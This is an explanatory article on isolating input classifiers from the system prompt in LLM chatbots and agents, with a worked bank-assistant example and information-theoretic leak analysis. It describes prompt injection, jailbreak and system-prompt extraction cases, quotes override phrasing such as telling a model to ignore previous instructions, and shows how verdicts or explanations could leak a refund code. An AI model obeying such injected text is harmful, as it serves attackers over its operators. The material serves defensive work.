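# Isolated input classifiers for language models: what separating them from the system prompt protects and what it leaves open

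## Prompt injection, guardrails and privilege separation

An input classifier is a model that labels a user's message before an application's main language model acts on it. Operators of chatbots and AI agents use one to catch messages that ask for forbidden content or try to take over the application. Its decision, called the verdict, is usually to allow or block the message, sometimes with a category or a score. An isolated classifier receives the user's text but not the system prompt, which is the developer's instructions to the main model and which users normally do not see. It also holds no secrets and cannot take actions. This isolation follows a practice from operating systems, where engineers have long run the code that handles untrusted input in a process with almost no rights, so that an attacker who takes over that process gains little.

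### One sequence for everything

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. Anything a developer wants the model to take into account has to be in that sequence. For example, a bookshop's chat assistant might have a system prompt that tells the model to help customers and to recommend only books in stock. When a customer types a question, the application fetches some reviews from the web to help with the answer. The application's code holds the system prompt, question and reviews as separate items, each with a role such as "system" or "user". A formatting step called a chat template then joins them into one sequence, with marker tokens to show where each role begins and ends. Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use for this step, warns in its documentation that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically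 worse.

Role markers matter a good deal, but only because of training. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that chat models process linear sequences of tokens, as all language models do, and have no built-in special handling of roles.

Agents are language models with tools such as web search or email. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe the usual loop, in which the software appends each tool's result to a context that already holds the system prompt and the user's request, gives the whole context back to the model, and takes the model's output as the next action. Every token in the context can contribute to that output, including tokens that a stranger wrote on a web page. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write this computation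 as $F(p \,\|\, d)$, where $F$ is the model, $p$ is the developer's prompt, $d$ is the data, and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The expression places no restriction on $d$, so the data can contain instructions.

SQL injection is a similar problem that databases have mostly solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the data, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers not to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection. A language model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data. Attack detectors, special training and markers around the data are all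 attempts to impose that distinction.

A preprint by three independent researchers tries to turn this into a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the embedding, the list of numbers into which a model converts each token. The word "you" gets the same numbers whether the developer or an attacker wrote it. They then ask how well any test could recover the origin of a piece of text from the model's internal numbers alone. If developer text and outside text are equally common, the best possible test has an error rate of

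$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (both kinds of text produce the same spread of internal numbers) to 1 (the two spreads do not overlap at all). The error reaches zero only when TV is exactly 1.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the overlap exists in the deeper layers of the network, where position and role markers have already had their effect. At a total variation distance of 0.98, the best test would be wrong one time in a hundred, which is fine for many purposes but not against an attacker who can keep rewording a message until it falls in that one per cent. The theorem also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to permit.

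Practitioners have reached much the same view without a mathematical argument. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that don't create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, other firms and several US universities, reports that persistent attackers have consistently found ways around explicit delimiters.

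### Injection, jailbreak, extraction

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its assigned task. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score CVs. One applicant uses a hidden line in the CV to tell the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This attack is indirect because the applicant only writes the CV and never touches the recruiter's system. In a direct attack, a user types the competing instruction into the chat.

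A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its safety rules forbid. For example, a pupil might get a children's homework helper to swear, against its rules, by asking for the lines of a drunken pirate in a school play. The model has broken a rule about content, but its task has not been replaced, since it is still answering its user. Jacob and colleagues set jailbreaks aside as a separate problem for roughly this reason.

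System prompt extraction is an attempt to make a model reveal the developer's hidden text. For example, a customer asks a bookshop's assistant to repeat whatever came before the conversation, and the reply reveals that the shop wants one publisher's novels mentioned first. That leak is embarrassing at most, but it would be worse if the developer had put a password in the system prompt.

These categories overlap, and an extraction attempt often takes the form of a direct injection. Kim and colleagues also describe a case, which they call data injection, that fits none of the definitions well. A user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide on the web and follow it, and the agent finds a fake guide. The fake guide does not override any instructions, because the user asked the agent to follow the guide it found.

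The user's role also varies, from victim in the CV and fake guide cases to attacker in the pirate and bookshop cases. Several of the strongest defences against prompt injection assume the user is trustworthy, whereas people build input classifiers largely because the user may not be.

### Guardrails on input, output and actions

A guardrail is any check outside the main model that can block, flag or change the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Input classifiers check the inputs. Jacob and colleagues discuss prompt injection detectors, which also check inputs and are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks to filter out suspicious text. They judge that these detectors often do well on fixed test sets but remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them.

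An output guardrail inspects the response before it reaches the user, and it does not have to be a model. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, recommends that an assistant show only links and images whose addresses match an approved list, because an attacker can otherwise extract private data by hiding it in an address.

Willison expects that having a person approve each action will fail as a guardrail, since users soon learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on a reference monitor, a component outside the model that compares every action with a security policy before the action runs. Whether an attacker has fooled the model then matters much less, because a blocked action does no damage. But the check protects only against the actions it covers. In one of the paper's eleven case studies, a coding agent needed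 human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for one common network utility, so data could leave through that utility.

David C's post ranks these measures in the same order, putting hard limits on what the system can do ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. An input classifier is therefore second-line protection in this ranking. The ranking fits agents with tools better than it fits a plain chatbot, which has no actions to limit. For a chatbot, an operator can only add checks on input and output from outside.

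### Least privilege and privilege separation

The rule that a component should have few rights has a standard source in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper of 1975, listed eight design principles, among them least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. An accident or error then does less damage, and anyone who suspects misuse of a privilege has fewer programs to audit. They also described the protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data that others can call only at designated entry points. (Their list includes a "separation of privilege" too, but that means a lock with two keys, which is a different idea from privilege separation.)

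Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. An SSH server needs superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, for a few operations that can occur at any time during a session. In the older design, a bug almost anywhere in about 44,000 lines of code could give an intruder those rights, sometimes without logging in.

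Provos and colleagues split the server into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child that the monitor starts. Before accepting data from the network, the child gives up its rights, confines itself to an empty directory in which it can create no files, and takes on an otherwise unused user identity. When it needs something that requires privilege, it sends the monitor a request from a short fixed list, and the monitor checks whether that request is allowed at that stage of the login. At first the child may request only parameters for the key exchange and a digital signature on it. It may then check whether a user name is valid, and after that submit a password for checking. The monitor shuts down if it receives a request out of turn.

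The list's contents matter as much as its short length. The server has to prove its identity with a private key, but no request on the list returns the key. Instead, the child sends a hash (a short digest of the exchanged values) and gets back a signature.

Provos and colleagues' security analysis assumes that an attacker completely controls the child. Before login, that attacker cannot read the machine's files, interfere with other people's sessions or obtain the key. The attacker can open network connections from the machine, gather some information about it, use up its processor time, and send malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug in the monitor. The guarantee therefore holds only if the operating system's interface and the monitor's handling of requests are sound. After login, the child runs with the rights of the logged-in user, so an attacker who takes it over gains only those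 rights.

Privilege separation in OpenSSH moved about two thirds of the code, including libraries, to the unprivileged side. It slowed logins only slightly, with an uncompressed login taking 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. It would also have prevented several known bugs from giving attackers superuser rights. One of those bugs was in an outside compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it.

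The child forwards the password to the monitor, which checks it and decides whether to allow the login. An attacker who controls the child therefore can't gain a login by sending the monitor false statements.

### The dual LLM pattern

In April 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a similar division for AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs). A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model processes anything that an outsider might have written, has no tools, and is "expected to have the potential to go rogue at any moment". Between them sits a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, Willison's design runs as follows:

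1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the latest email and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email. The privileged model gets the name and none of the text.
4. The privileged model outputs an instruction to have the quarantined model summarise VAR1.
5. The controller puts the real text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
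6. The privileged model outputs an instruction to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the words on the screen.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the only model that processes it cannot delete anything. The summary may still be false, or may contain text meant to talk the user into something foolish. The protection depends on never passing free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison allows an exception for labels from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can verify, and Jacob and colleagues later extended it to other typed output, such as numbers and yes-or-no answers.

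Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model defeats its purpose. It also rules out many useful tasks. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes bugs in a code repository. Outsiders write the bug reports, so under the strict pattern the privileged model cannot read them and has to guess what is broken. Willison has since welcomed CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, as a fix for a flaw in the pattern. CaMeL converts the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checks the data going in and out of each step.

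The pattern assumes that the user's input is safe. If someone tricks the user into pasting in a stranger's text, that text goes straight to the privileged model.

### The main model still reads the message

An isolated input classifier is much like the quarantined model. It takes in text that may be hostile, has almost no privileges, and returns something short. But if its verdict on the user's message is "allow", the application joins the same message to the system prompt and gives both to the main model. The component that has the hidden instructions, and perhaps the tools, therefore still processes the full suspect text. Neither of the older designs has this step. In OpenSSH, the child deals with the network traffic and the monitor gets requests from a fixed list. In Willison's pattern, the privileged model gets a variable name instead of the text.

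A developer cannot stop the main model from reading the user's message, because in a chat application that message is the task. Willison's privileged model also reads the user's input. He allows this because he treats that input as trusted, an assumption that an operator who installs an input classifier has given up.

Isolation limits what an attacker can gain inside the classifier, which has no system prompt to copy and no tools to misuse, but it doesn't limit what gets through when the verdict is wrong. In OpenSSH, the child process passes a password to the monitor process, which checks it, whereas the classifier does the checking itself. An attacker who obtains a false "allow" can therefore reach the main model much as if there were no classifier. Any remaining resistance has to come from the main model's training or from guardrails on its output and actions.

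## How an input classifier is kept apart from the system prompt

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers. The system prompt tells the main model to be polite, to answer questions about accounts and cards, and to refund each customer one disputed card fee of £30 or less a year without asking for evidence. The bank keeps the refund rule confidential because customers who knew it would dispute every small fee. The system prompt also contains an internal code, GW-417, which the main model must include in every refund request it sends to the bank's payment system. Putting such a code in a prompt is an easy mistake to make. The bank now adds an isolated classifier to screen what customers type.

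### One message, step by step

A customer's message takes this route:

1. The application receives the message and holds it as a separate item, without joining it to the system prompt.
2. The application sends the message to the classifier, with a written policy if the classifier needs one. The classifier gets no system prompt, refund code, account records, tools or memory of earlier conversations.
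3. The classifier returns a verdict, such as "block", perhaps with a category and a score.
4. Ordinary code checks the verdict. If it is "block", the code sends the customer a stock reply and stops.
5. If the verdict is "allow", the code joins the message to the system prompt and runs the main model, which has the refund rule, the code and the tools.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for developers, has a short program that works this way. A customer support agent has one set of instructions, and a separate checking model has its own, which tell it to detect requests for help with maths homework. The checking model must return a true-or-false field and its reasoning as text. One line of ordinary code tests the field, and if it is true, the program raises an error before the support agent starts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a classifier from Astroware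 AI, describes the same division of work. The classifier supplies a signal, and the application decides whether to allow the message, block it, log it or pass it to a person.

Deciding whether the classifier should see the conversation history is harder than deciding whether it should see the system prompt. Amazon Web Services lets developers exclude the history from the check, along with system instructions and search results. A bank that wants the classifier to see some history could pass it the customer's earlier messages. Including the assistant's earlier replies is riskier because the main model wrote them with the system prompt in its context, so they may repeat parts of it.

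A developer can isolate a classifier from the system prompt without using a separate supplier or machine. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a developer can send the whole prompt to Amazon's service with tags around the user's words, and the filter then evaluates only the tagged part. AWS's reason is to avoid flagging the developer's own text, not to keep it secret. A developer's instruction that the model is a banking assistant looks very much like an attacker's instruction that the model is a chemistry expert. If the developer leaves out the tags, AWS warns, the service does not filter these requests for prompt attacks at all.

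### Two designs, each with a policy

Let $u$ be the user's text, $s$ the system prompt, $p$ the classifier policy, $g$ the classifier and $c$ its verdict. (Jacob and colleagues' formula uses $p$ for the developer's prompt, which is $s$ here.) An isolated classifier computes

$$c = g(u, p)$$

and a classifier that also receives the system prompt computes

$$c = g(u, s, p)$$

In both designs the customer then gets a reply $r$ from the main model $F$, or a stock refusal:

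$$r = \begin{cases} F(s \,\|\, u) & \text{if } c = \text{allow} \\ \text{stock reply} & \text{if } c = \text{block} \end{cases}$$

An attacker who wants forbidden content therefore has to get past both the classifier $g$ and the main model $F$. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts an attack as successful only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the main model still produces something harmful.

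A developer might choose the second design to get better verdicts. If a customer asks for the largest fee that the bank will refund without evidence, the question looks like any other question about fees, and only a classifier that has the system prompt can connect it to a confidential rule.

An isolated classifier runs without the system prompt, but it still needs a policy for deciding which messages to block. The policy can be specific to the application, like OpenAI's homework check. The bank's policy might block requests for the assistant's hidden instructions, attempts to give the assistant a new role, and requests for help with fraud, but allow other questions about banking.

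That policy contains nothing the bank needs to hide. An attacker who obtained it would learn what kinds of message the bank blocks, which is some help, but not the refund rule or the code. If a developer pasted the refund rule into $p$ so that the classifier would know what to protect, the classifier would have part of $s$ and would no longer be isolated from it.

### Small encoder classifiers

An encoder is a language model that converts a passage into numbers instead of writing text. For classification, developers add a final layer that turns those numbers into a score for each class, such as 0.03 for "attack". The classifier receives only the message. Its policy is entirely in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so developers must retrain it to change the policy. Its output is always typed because it can produce only scores.

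Meta's Prompt Guard models classify input without seeing the system prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first as a small filter for jailbreaks in the user's text and instructions hidden in text from third parties. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this version was meant to detect any attempt to redirect a model's goals, but it flagged too many harmless texts because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Meta therefore trained its successor, Prompt Guard 2, to detect only explicit jailbreak techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions. Phrases like that are suspicious in almost any application, so a classifier can recognise them without the system prompt.

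On Meta's private English test set, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. The first version caught 21.2% at the same false-positive rate. Meta also enlarged the training data and changed the training method, so the narrower policy was not the only cause of the improvement.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, independently tested fifteen detectors on text that tools return to agents and found lower figures. When the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 69.4% of the injected ones on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and 57.9% on a benchmark of simulated customer service. Customers' messages differ from tool outputs, so these figures do not apply directly to the bank. Liu argues that detectors differ because each works well on text whose form resembles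 its training examples, and this probably applies to the bank too.

### Fine-tuned language models

A second way to build a classifier is to train a text-generating model to write verdicts. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta did this with a version of Llama 2 in *Llama Guard* (2023). Each input to Llama Guard has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the category codes on a second line. The probability of the first word serves as a score.

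Llama Guard's policy is ordinary text in its prompt, which a developer can edit. The model could have memorised the original six categories and ignored any edits, so Inan and colleagues removed the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". A request for illegal weapons then counts as safe under a policy that does not mention weapons, which is correct because the developer decides what to forbid.

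HaloGuard 1.0, released in July 2026, also writes its verdict as text, but its policy is trained into its weights. Its developers first wrote a "constitution" of 46 policy files with 2,940 subcategories and used it to generate most of about 1.23 million training records. For each harmful subcategory, they also produced harmless requests on the same topic with much the same vocabulary. For example, a question about how investigators detect accelerants is the harmless counterpart to a request for help with arson. These pairs are meant to stop the classifier from blocking a message for its vocabulary alone. At run time, HaloGuard returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, a main category, a confidence score and any other categories that apply.

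On average across seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model missed 7.7% of harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the larger model flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts in the abstract but 4.7% in the results, so it is unclear whether it did better than the smaller model on those. Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard, chose the benchmarks and ran the tests.

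A bank that installs a ready-made classifier also adopts its developer's policy. HaloGuard's harmful categories fall into twelve groups, including weapons, fraud, self-harm and privacy, but none is about extracting a system prompt. A request for the assistant's hidden instructions could therefore count as safe under HaloGuard's policy. AWS's filter has a category for such requests, but only in one of its two service tiers.

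### General models as judges

The quickest way to get a classifier is to give an ordinary language model a written policy and ask it to classify the input. *PromptShield* (2025) compared such models with trained detectors. Its prompt defines prompt injection and tells the model to answer only 1 if the input contains an injection or 0 if it does not. AWS's *Prompt injection security* describes a similar option for agents, in which a general model assesses whether the user's input is safe. Developers can add their own categories and write code to interpret the answer.

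With this build, a developer can change the policy in a minute without any training data. The judge can be the main model itself, because isolation depends on what is in the input sequence, not on which weights process it. The bank would call the model once with $p$ and $u$, and again with $s$ and $u$.

Using a large general model as the classifier requires a full run of that model for every message. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) compared general models, including GPT-4o, with their own encoders of about 400 million parameters. They describe the general models as substantially slower and their encoders as fast on ordinary processors. They work for a company that sells this kind of protection, but one would expect smaller models to run faster.

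In Liu's tests, two prompted judges detected fewer injections than the best small detector, despite being larger. At a 1% false positive rate, the judges caught 54% to 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, while the best small detector caught 82.2% on one and all of them on the other. Both judges were still small models from 2024, and Liu tried only one wording of the prompt. A current large model might do much better, at a higher price per message.

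The three builds compare as follows, with HaloGuard on a separate line because its policy is in its weights:

| Build | What the classifier receives | Output | Input length | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (Prompt Guard 2) | The message | A score | 512 tokens at a time | 19 or 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor, depending on model size (Chennabasappa and colleagues) |
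| Fine-tuned model, written policy (Llama Guard) | Policy, message and output format | "Safe" or "unsafe", with category codes | 4,096 tokens in training, policy included | One run of a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuned model, learned policy (HaloGuard 1.0) | The message | Verdict, categories and confidence | 1,200 tokens in training | One run of a model with 0.8 or 4 billion parameters |
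| General model as judge | Policy and message | Whatever format the prompt requests | The general model's own limit | One run of a larger model, 7 or 8 billion parameters in Liu's test |

The main model can usually take in far more text than a small classifier, so if the application cuts a long message to fit the classifier, the main model still processes the unchecked part. Prompt Guard's documentation tells developers to split long text into segments, and Liu used the highest segment score. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends overlapping windows and flags the whole message if any window is unsafe. A 10,000-token message then takes about four runs with 4,096-token windows. Because the runs add delay, Astroware AI intends the overlapping windows mainly for checks after the event.

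Splitting a message into windows also adds false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag $1 - 0.99^4$, or almost 4%, of harmless messages with four windows.

### From a score to a verdict

Most of these classifiers produce a score, and the application blocks the message if the score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. For example, if the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and 20 are attacks, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate blocks about 100 harmless messages a day, or five for every attack, even if it catches all 20 attacks.

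A classifier that catches most injections at one threshold may miss nearly all of them at another. At its default threshold, an encoder called PIGuard caught almost three quarters of the AgentDojo injections in Liu's test, but it also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the injections. At the same false positive rate, it caught 95.1% on a different benchmark, but PIGuard had been trained on that benchmark's training examples. A bank would learn little from either number and would do better to choose its threshold using a sample of its own customers' messages.

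Products give developers different amounts of control. HaloGuard has a separate threshold for each label, so it can flag a possible weapons request at a lower score than a request for legal advice. AWS offers four levels, from "None" to "High", and a mode that reports attacks without blocking them. The bank could run that mode for a week and count the innocent customers the filter would have turned away.

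Checking the input may also cause more wrongful refusals than checking the output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that refusals of harmless requests rose by 95% when Meta used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Llama Guard, to filter what users sent to Llama 3. Filtering the model's responses with the same classifier raised them by only 25%. In the category of child sexual exploitation, the two filters cut violations by similar amounts, 53% for the input filter and 47% for the output filter.

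### Verdicts that come late or not at all

The application can wait for the verdict before it starts the main model, or run the two at the same time. Wang and colleagues define a guardrail's extra delay as the response time with the guardrail minus the response time without it. Let $T_g$ be the classifier's running time and $T_F$ the main model's. Waiting then adds $T_g$ to every allowed message. Running both at once adds

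$$\max(T_g, T_F) - T_F$$

which is zero whenever the classifier finishes first. With a small encoder the difference hardly matters, because 92 milliseconds is under 5% of a two-second reply. With a large model as judge, waiting could double the customer's wait.

If the classifier and the main model run at the same time, the main model may start work on a message that the classifier is about to block. The application can hold back the text of a reply until the classifier's verdict arrives, but if the model has already sent a refund request with the code GW-417, the money may be gone. OpenAI recommends waiting for the classifier when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and running both at once when speed matters more. As a compromise, the bank could let the main model draft its reply early while the application holds every tool call until the verdict arrives.

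When a classifier returns no usable verdict, the default tends to be to let the message through. If a check fails to run, for example because of a mistyped model name, OpenAI's guardrails library treats it as passed unless the developer turns on a strict mode. The *PromptShield* experiments counted any answer other than 0 or 1 as harmless. These defaults keep a service running, but they give an attacker a reason to try to make the classifier fail. A bank might prefer to block messages that have no verdict, and accept that a classifier outage would make its assistant unavailable.

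Some text never reaches the classifier. In OpenAI's software for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so if the bank's assistant hands a dispute to a second agent, the input check does not run again.

### Two messages through both designs

Suppose the bank uses a general model as its classifier and waits for each verdict. A customer asks why the bank charged her £25 for a late card payment and whether she can have it back. In the isolated design, the classifier receives this question and the bank's policy and returns "allow". The application then joins the question to the system prompt. The main model applies the refund rule, sends a refund request with the code, and tells the customer she will get her £25 back.

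If the classifier also receives the system prompt, it still returns "allow" and the customer gets the same answer, but the refund code has now been in the context of two models.

Another user asks the assistant to repeat everything that came before the conversation. The isolated classifier has a policy against requests for hidden instructions, so it should return "block", and the user then gets the stock reply. The content of the refund rule does not affect the verdict, because $s$ is not an input to $g$. If the classifier wrongly returns "allow", the main model processes the request with the rule and the code in its context.

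A classifier that can see the system prompt would probably block this message too. But it would also have received the request to repeat the text before the conversation, which in its context includes the refund rule and the code. If the application requires a written explanation of the verdict, as OpenAI's homework check does, that explanation could contain GW-417. The code could then end up in a log or in an error message on the user's screen, even though the main model never received the message.

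## Which attacks the separation prevents

The application never sends the refund code GW-417 to the isolated classifier, so the classifier cannot put the code in its explanation except by guessing it. Computer scientists call the general form of this guarantee non-interference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for systems with many users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. To test this, one takes any sequence of commands, deletes the first group's uses of those commands, and checks that the second group would see the same thing.

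Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* give a version of non-interference for a single program, in which the output stays the same if only the secret inputs change. For the isolated classifier, if the user's text $u$ and the classifier policy $p$ are fixed, changing the system prompt $s$ cannot change the verdict $c$. The bank could replace its whole system prompt with unrelated text, and the classifier would still give every message the same verdict.

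### The guarantee in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit. Let $C$, $S$ and $U$ be the verdict, the system prompt and the user's text, treated as unknown quantities. For a fixed policy, the amount that a verdict reveals about the system prompt to someone who knows the message is

$$I(C;S \mid U) = H(C \mid U) - H(C \mid U,S)$$

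where $H(C \mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the verdict when one knows only the message, and $H(C \mid U,S)$ is the uncertainty when one also knows the system prompt.

For an isolated classifier the difference is zero. If the classifier always gives the same message the same verdict, the message determines the verdict and both terms are zero. If its output is partly random, the verdict may vary from run to run, but knowing the system prompt does not help predict it, so the two terms are equal. The Purdue slides leave out randomised programs because non-interference is harder to define for them. This case is easy only because the classifier does not take $s$ as an input.

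In *Quantitative Information Flow*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010) prove that a deterministic program is non-interferent exactly when this quantity is zero for every probability distribution over the inputs. The guarantee therefore holds whatever an attacker already believes about the bank's system prompt.

The condition on $U$ is necessary because a bank's customers and a game company's players send different kinds of messages, so someone with only a list of verdicts might be able to tell which assistant it came from. That information comes from the messages, though, and an attacker already knows the messages they wrote.

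A classifier that also receives the system prompt (the shared-context design) has no such guarantee. If it is deterministic, the second term is zero and the leak equals $H(C \mid U)$. *NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on measuring leaks in software, makes this point for deterministic programs in general. A verdict then leaks exactly as much information as the attacker could not predict. A developer gives the classifier the system prompt so that some verdicts will depend on it, and any such dependence is interference. Any improvement in judgement from $s$ therefore comes with some possible leak of $s$, although the leak may be tiny.

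### Routes around the guarantee

The equation treats the user's message as given, but a message can contain part of the system prompt. Suppose the main model tells a customer that the bank refunds small fees without evidence, and she pastes that reply into her next message. The classifier now has part of the refund rule in its input and may repeat it in an explanation. She learns nothing new, but the company that supplies the classifier may log the explanation.

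*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) studies systems in which information may flow only through certain intermediaries, using a form of non-interference that Haigh and Young had developed. One example is a device that encrypts network traffic. The body of a message may reach the network only through the encryption unit, while the header takes a separate bypass because the network's switches have to read it. In the bank's case, the system prompt can reach the classifier only through the main model's replies and then a user's message, so a guardrail on those replies also limits what can reach the classifier from the prompt.

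Developers can also undo the isolation by accident. If the application logs each verdict beside the system prompt and later gives the classifier log entries as examples of past decisions, $s$ is back in the classifier's input. A stock reply can disclose the rule too. If the bank answers every blocked message by saying it cannot discuss refunds under £30, the user learns the limit even though the classifier never had it.

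Information about the system prompt can also leak more subtly, through timing. If the classifier and the main model share a processor, processing a long system prompt might slightly delay other users' verdicts. According to the Purdue slides, non-interference covers hidden channels like this only if the definition of the output includes them.

### Recovering the refund code

The bank's refund code has three digits after "GW-", so an attacker who knows the format faces 1,000 possible codes, or about 10 bits of uncertainty. In the shared-context design, a written explanation can reveal all 10 bits at once, while a verdict of only "allow" or "block" can reveal at most one bit.

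Usually it reveals much less. Yasuoka and Terauchi give the example of a login program that compares a guess with a password. With four equally likely passwords, the program's answer reveals 0.81 bits on average, whereas printing the password would reveal two. With 1,000 equally likely passwords, the answer to a first guess reveals only about 0.01 bits.

Small leaks add up, however. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives a simple bound: if each reply leaks at most $\ell$ bits on average, the number of messages $T$ needed to recover a secret $S$ satisfies

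$$T \geq \frac{H(S)}{\ell}$$

An attacker who could make each verdict rule out half of the remaining codes would need only ten messages. An attacker who could test only one code at a time would need about 500 on average. A limit on messages per customer would stop the slow attack but probably not the fast one. The bank can't easily know in advance which kinds of question a shared-context classifier will answer.

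The refund rule may be easier to recover than the code. A shared-context classifier meant to protect the rule might block a request for a £28 refund without evidence but allow the same request for £35. The classifier would be working as the bank intended, but its verdicts would depend on the limit, so a user could find the limit from a handful of them.

In the isolated design $\ell$ is zero, so no number of verdicts is enough to recover the system prompt. Operators who still prefer the shared-context design should at least hide the classifier's explanations from users. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) estimates that showing a model's reasoning or its token probabilities adds about half a bit of leakage per query. That estimate comes from attacks on main models, so the figure for a classifier could be quite different.

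### Hostile system prompts

The same equation shows that the separation also protects the classifier from the system prompt, which matters when whoever wrote the prompt is not trustworthy. The bank writes its own system prompt, but on some platforms, such as OpenAI's GPT Store, anyone can write one to create an assistant. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,850 prompts from the GPT Store and a similar Hugging Face service as training data. They describe broad agreement that the system prompt should override conflicting instructions in other messages.

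Suppose a platform screens all user messages for requests for help with fraud, and a developer publishes an assistant that writes fake letters from banks. The developer claims in the system prompt that all the assistant's users are fraud investigators and that safety checks should allow their requests. A shared-context classifier receives this claim in the system prompt, where models are trained to follow instructions.

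The platform could tell the classifier to treat the system prompt as evidence and ignore any instructions in it. But the classifier would then have to reliably rank the authority of different texts within one input, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of robust privilege levels within a model's input as an open problem. An isolated classifier never receives the system prompt, so it gives a message the same verdict in every assistant on the platform.

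Preventing developers from switching off the classifier gets less attention than secrecy, but it may matter more to a platform operator. A developer who can switch it off can harm anyone, while the harm from a leaked system prompt falls mostly on the developer who wrote it.

Separation protects only the classifier's verdict. A hostile developer can still tell the main model to help with fraud, or design an assistant in which innocent-looking messages produce harmful answers. The platform must also control the classifier policy $p$, because a developer who can edit it can ask for leniency there. Separation also has a drawback for honest developers, since a firm that trains fraud investigators has no way to explain this to the classifier.

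### If an attacker takes over the classifier

User text can mislead a classifier, and in the worst case an attacker controls everything it outputs. If the output is limited to "allow" or "block", the attacker can only pass the message on to the main model, as any false "allow" does, or block their own message. The classifier keeps no memory between messages, so the attacker's text does not affect how it classifies the next customer's message.

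An attacker cannot use the classifier to send a refund request or look up an account, because the classifier has no tools and no access to records. If a bank let it check whether a customer has a history of disputed payments, the classifier's verdicts could improve, but a successful attacker would then have a way to reach account data before the main model started.

Goguen and Meseguer warned against a similar temptation in 1982, when designers of secure systems often let a "trusted process" break the general security policy. They thought it needlessly dangerous to give such components unrestricted use of a system's resources, and wanted designers to state precisely how each one may interact with the rest of the system and then verify it. A shared-context classifier is much like a trusted process, since the secrecy of the system prompt depends on the classifier behaving correctly. The precise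 statement is short for an isolated classifier, which receives $u$ and $p$ and returns a verdict.

If the verdict includes a written explanation, the attacker also controls text that other software or the bank's staff may read, so typed output limits harm the most.

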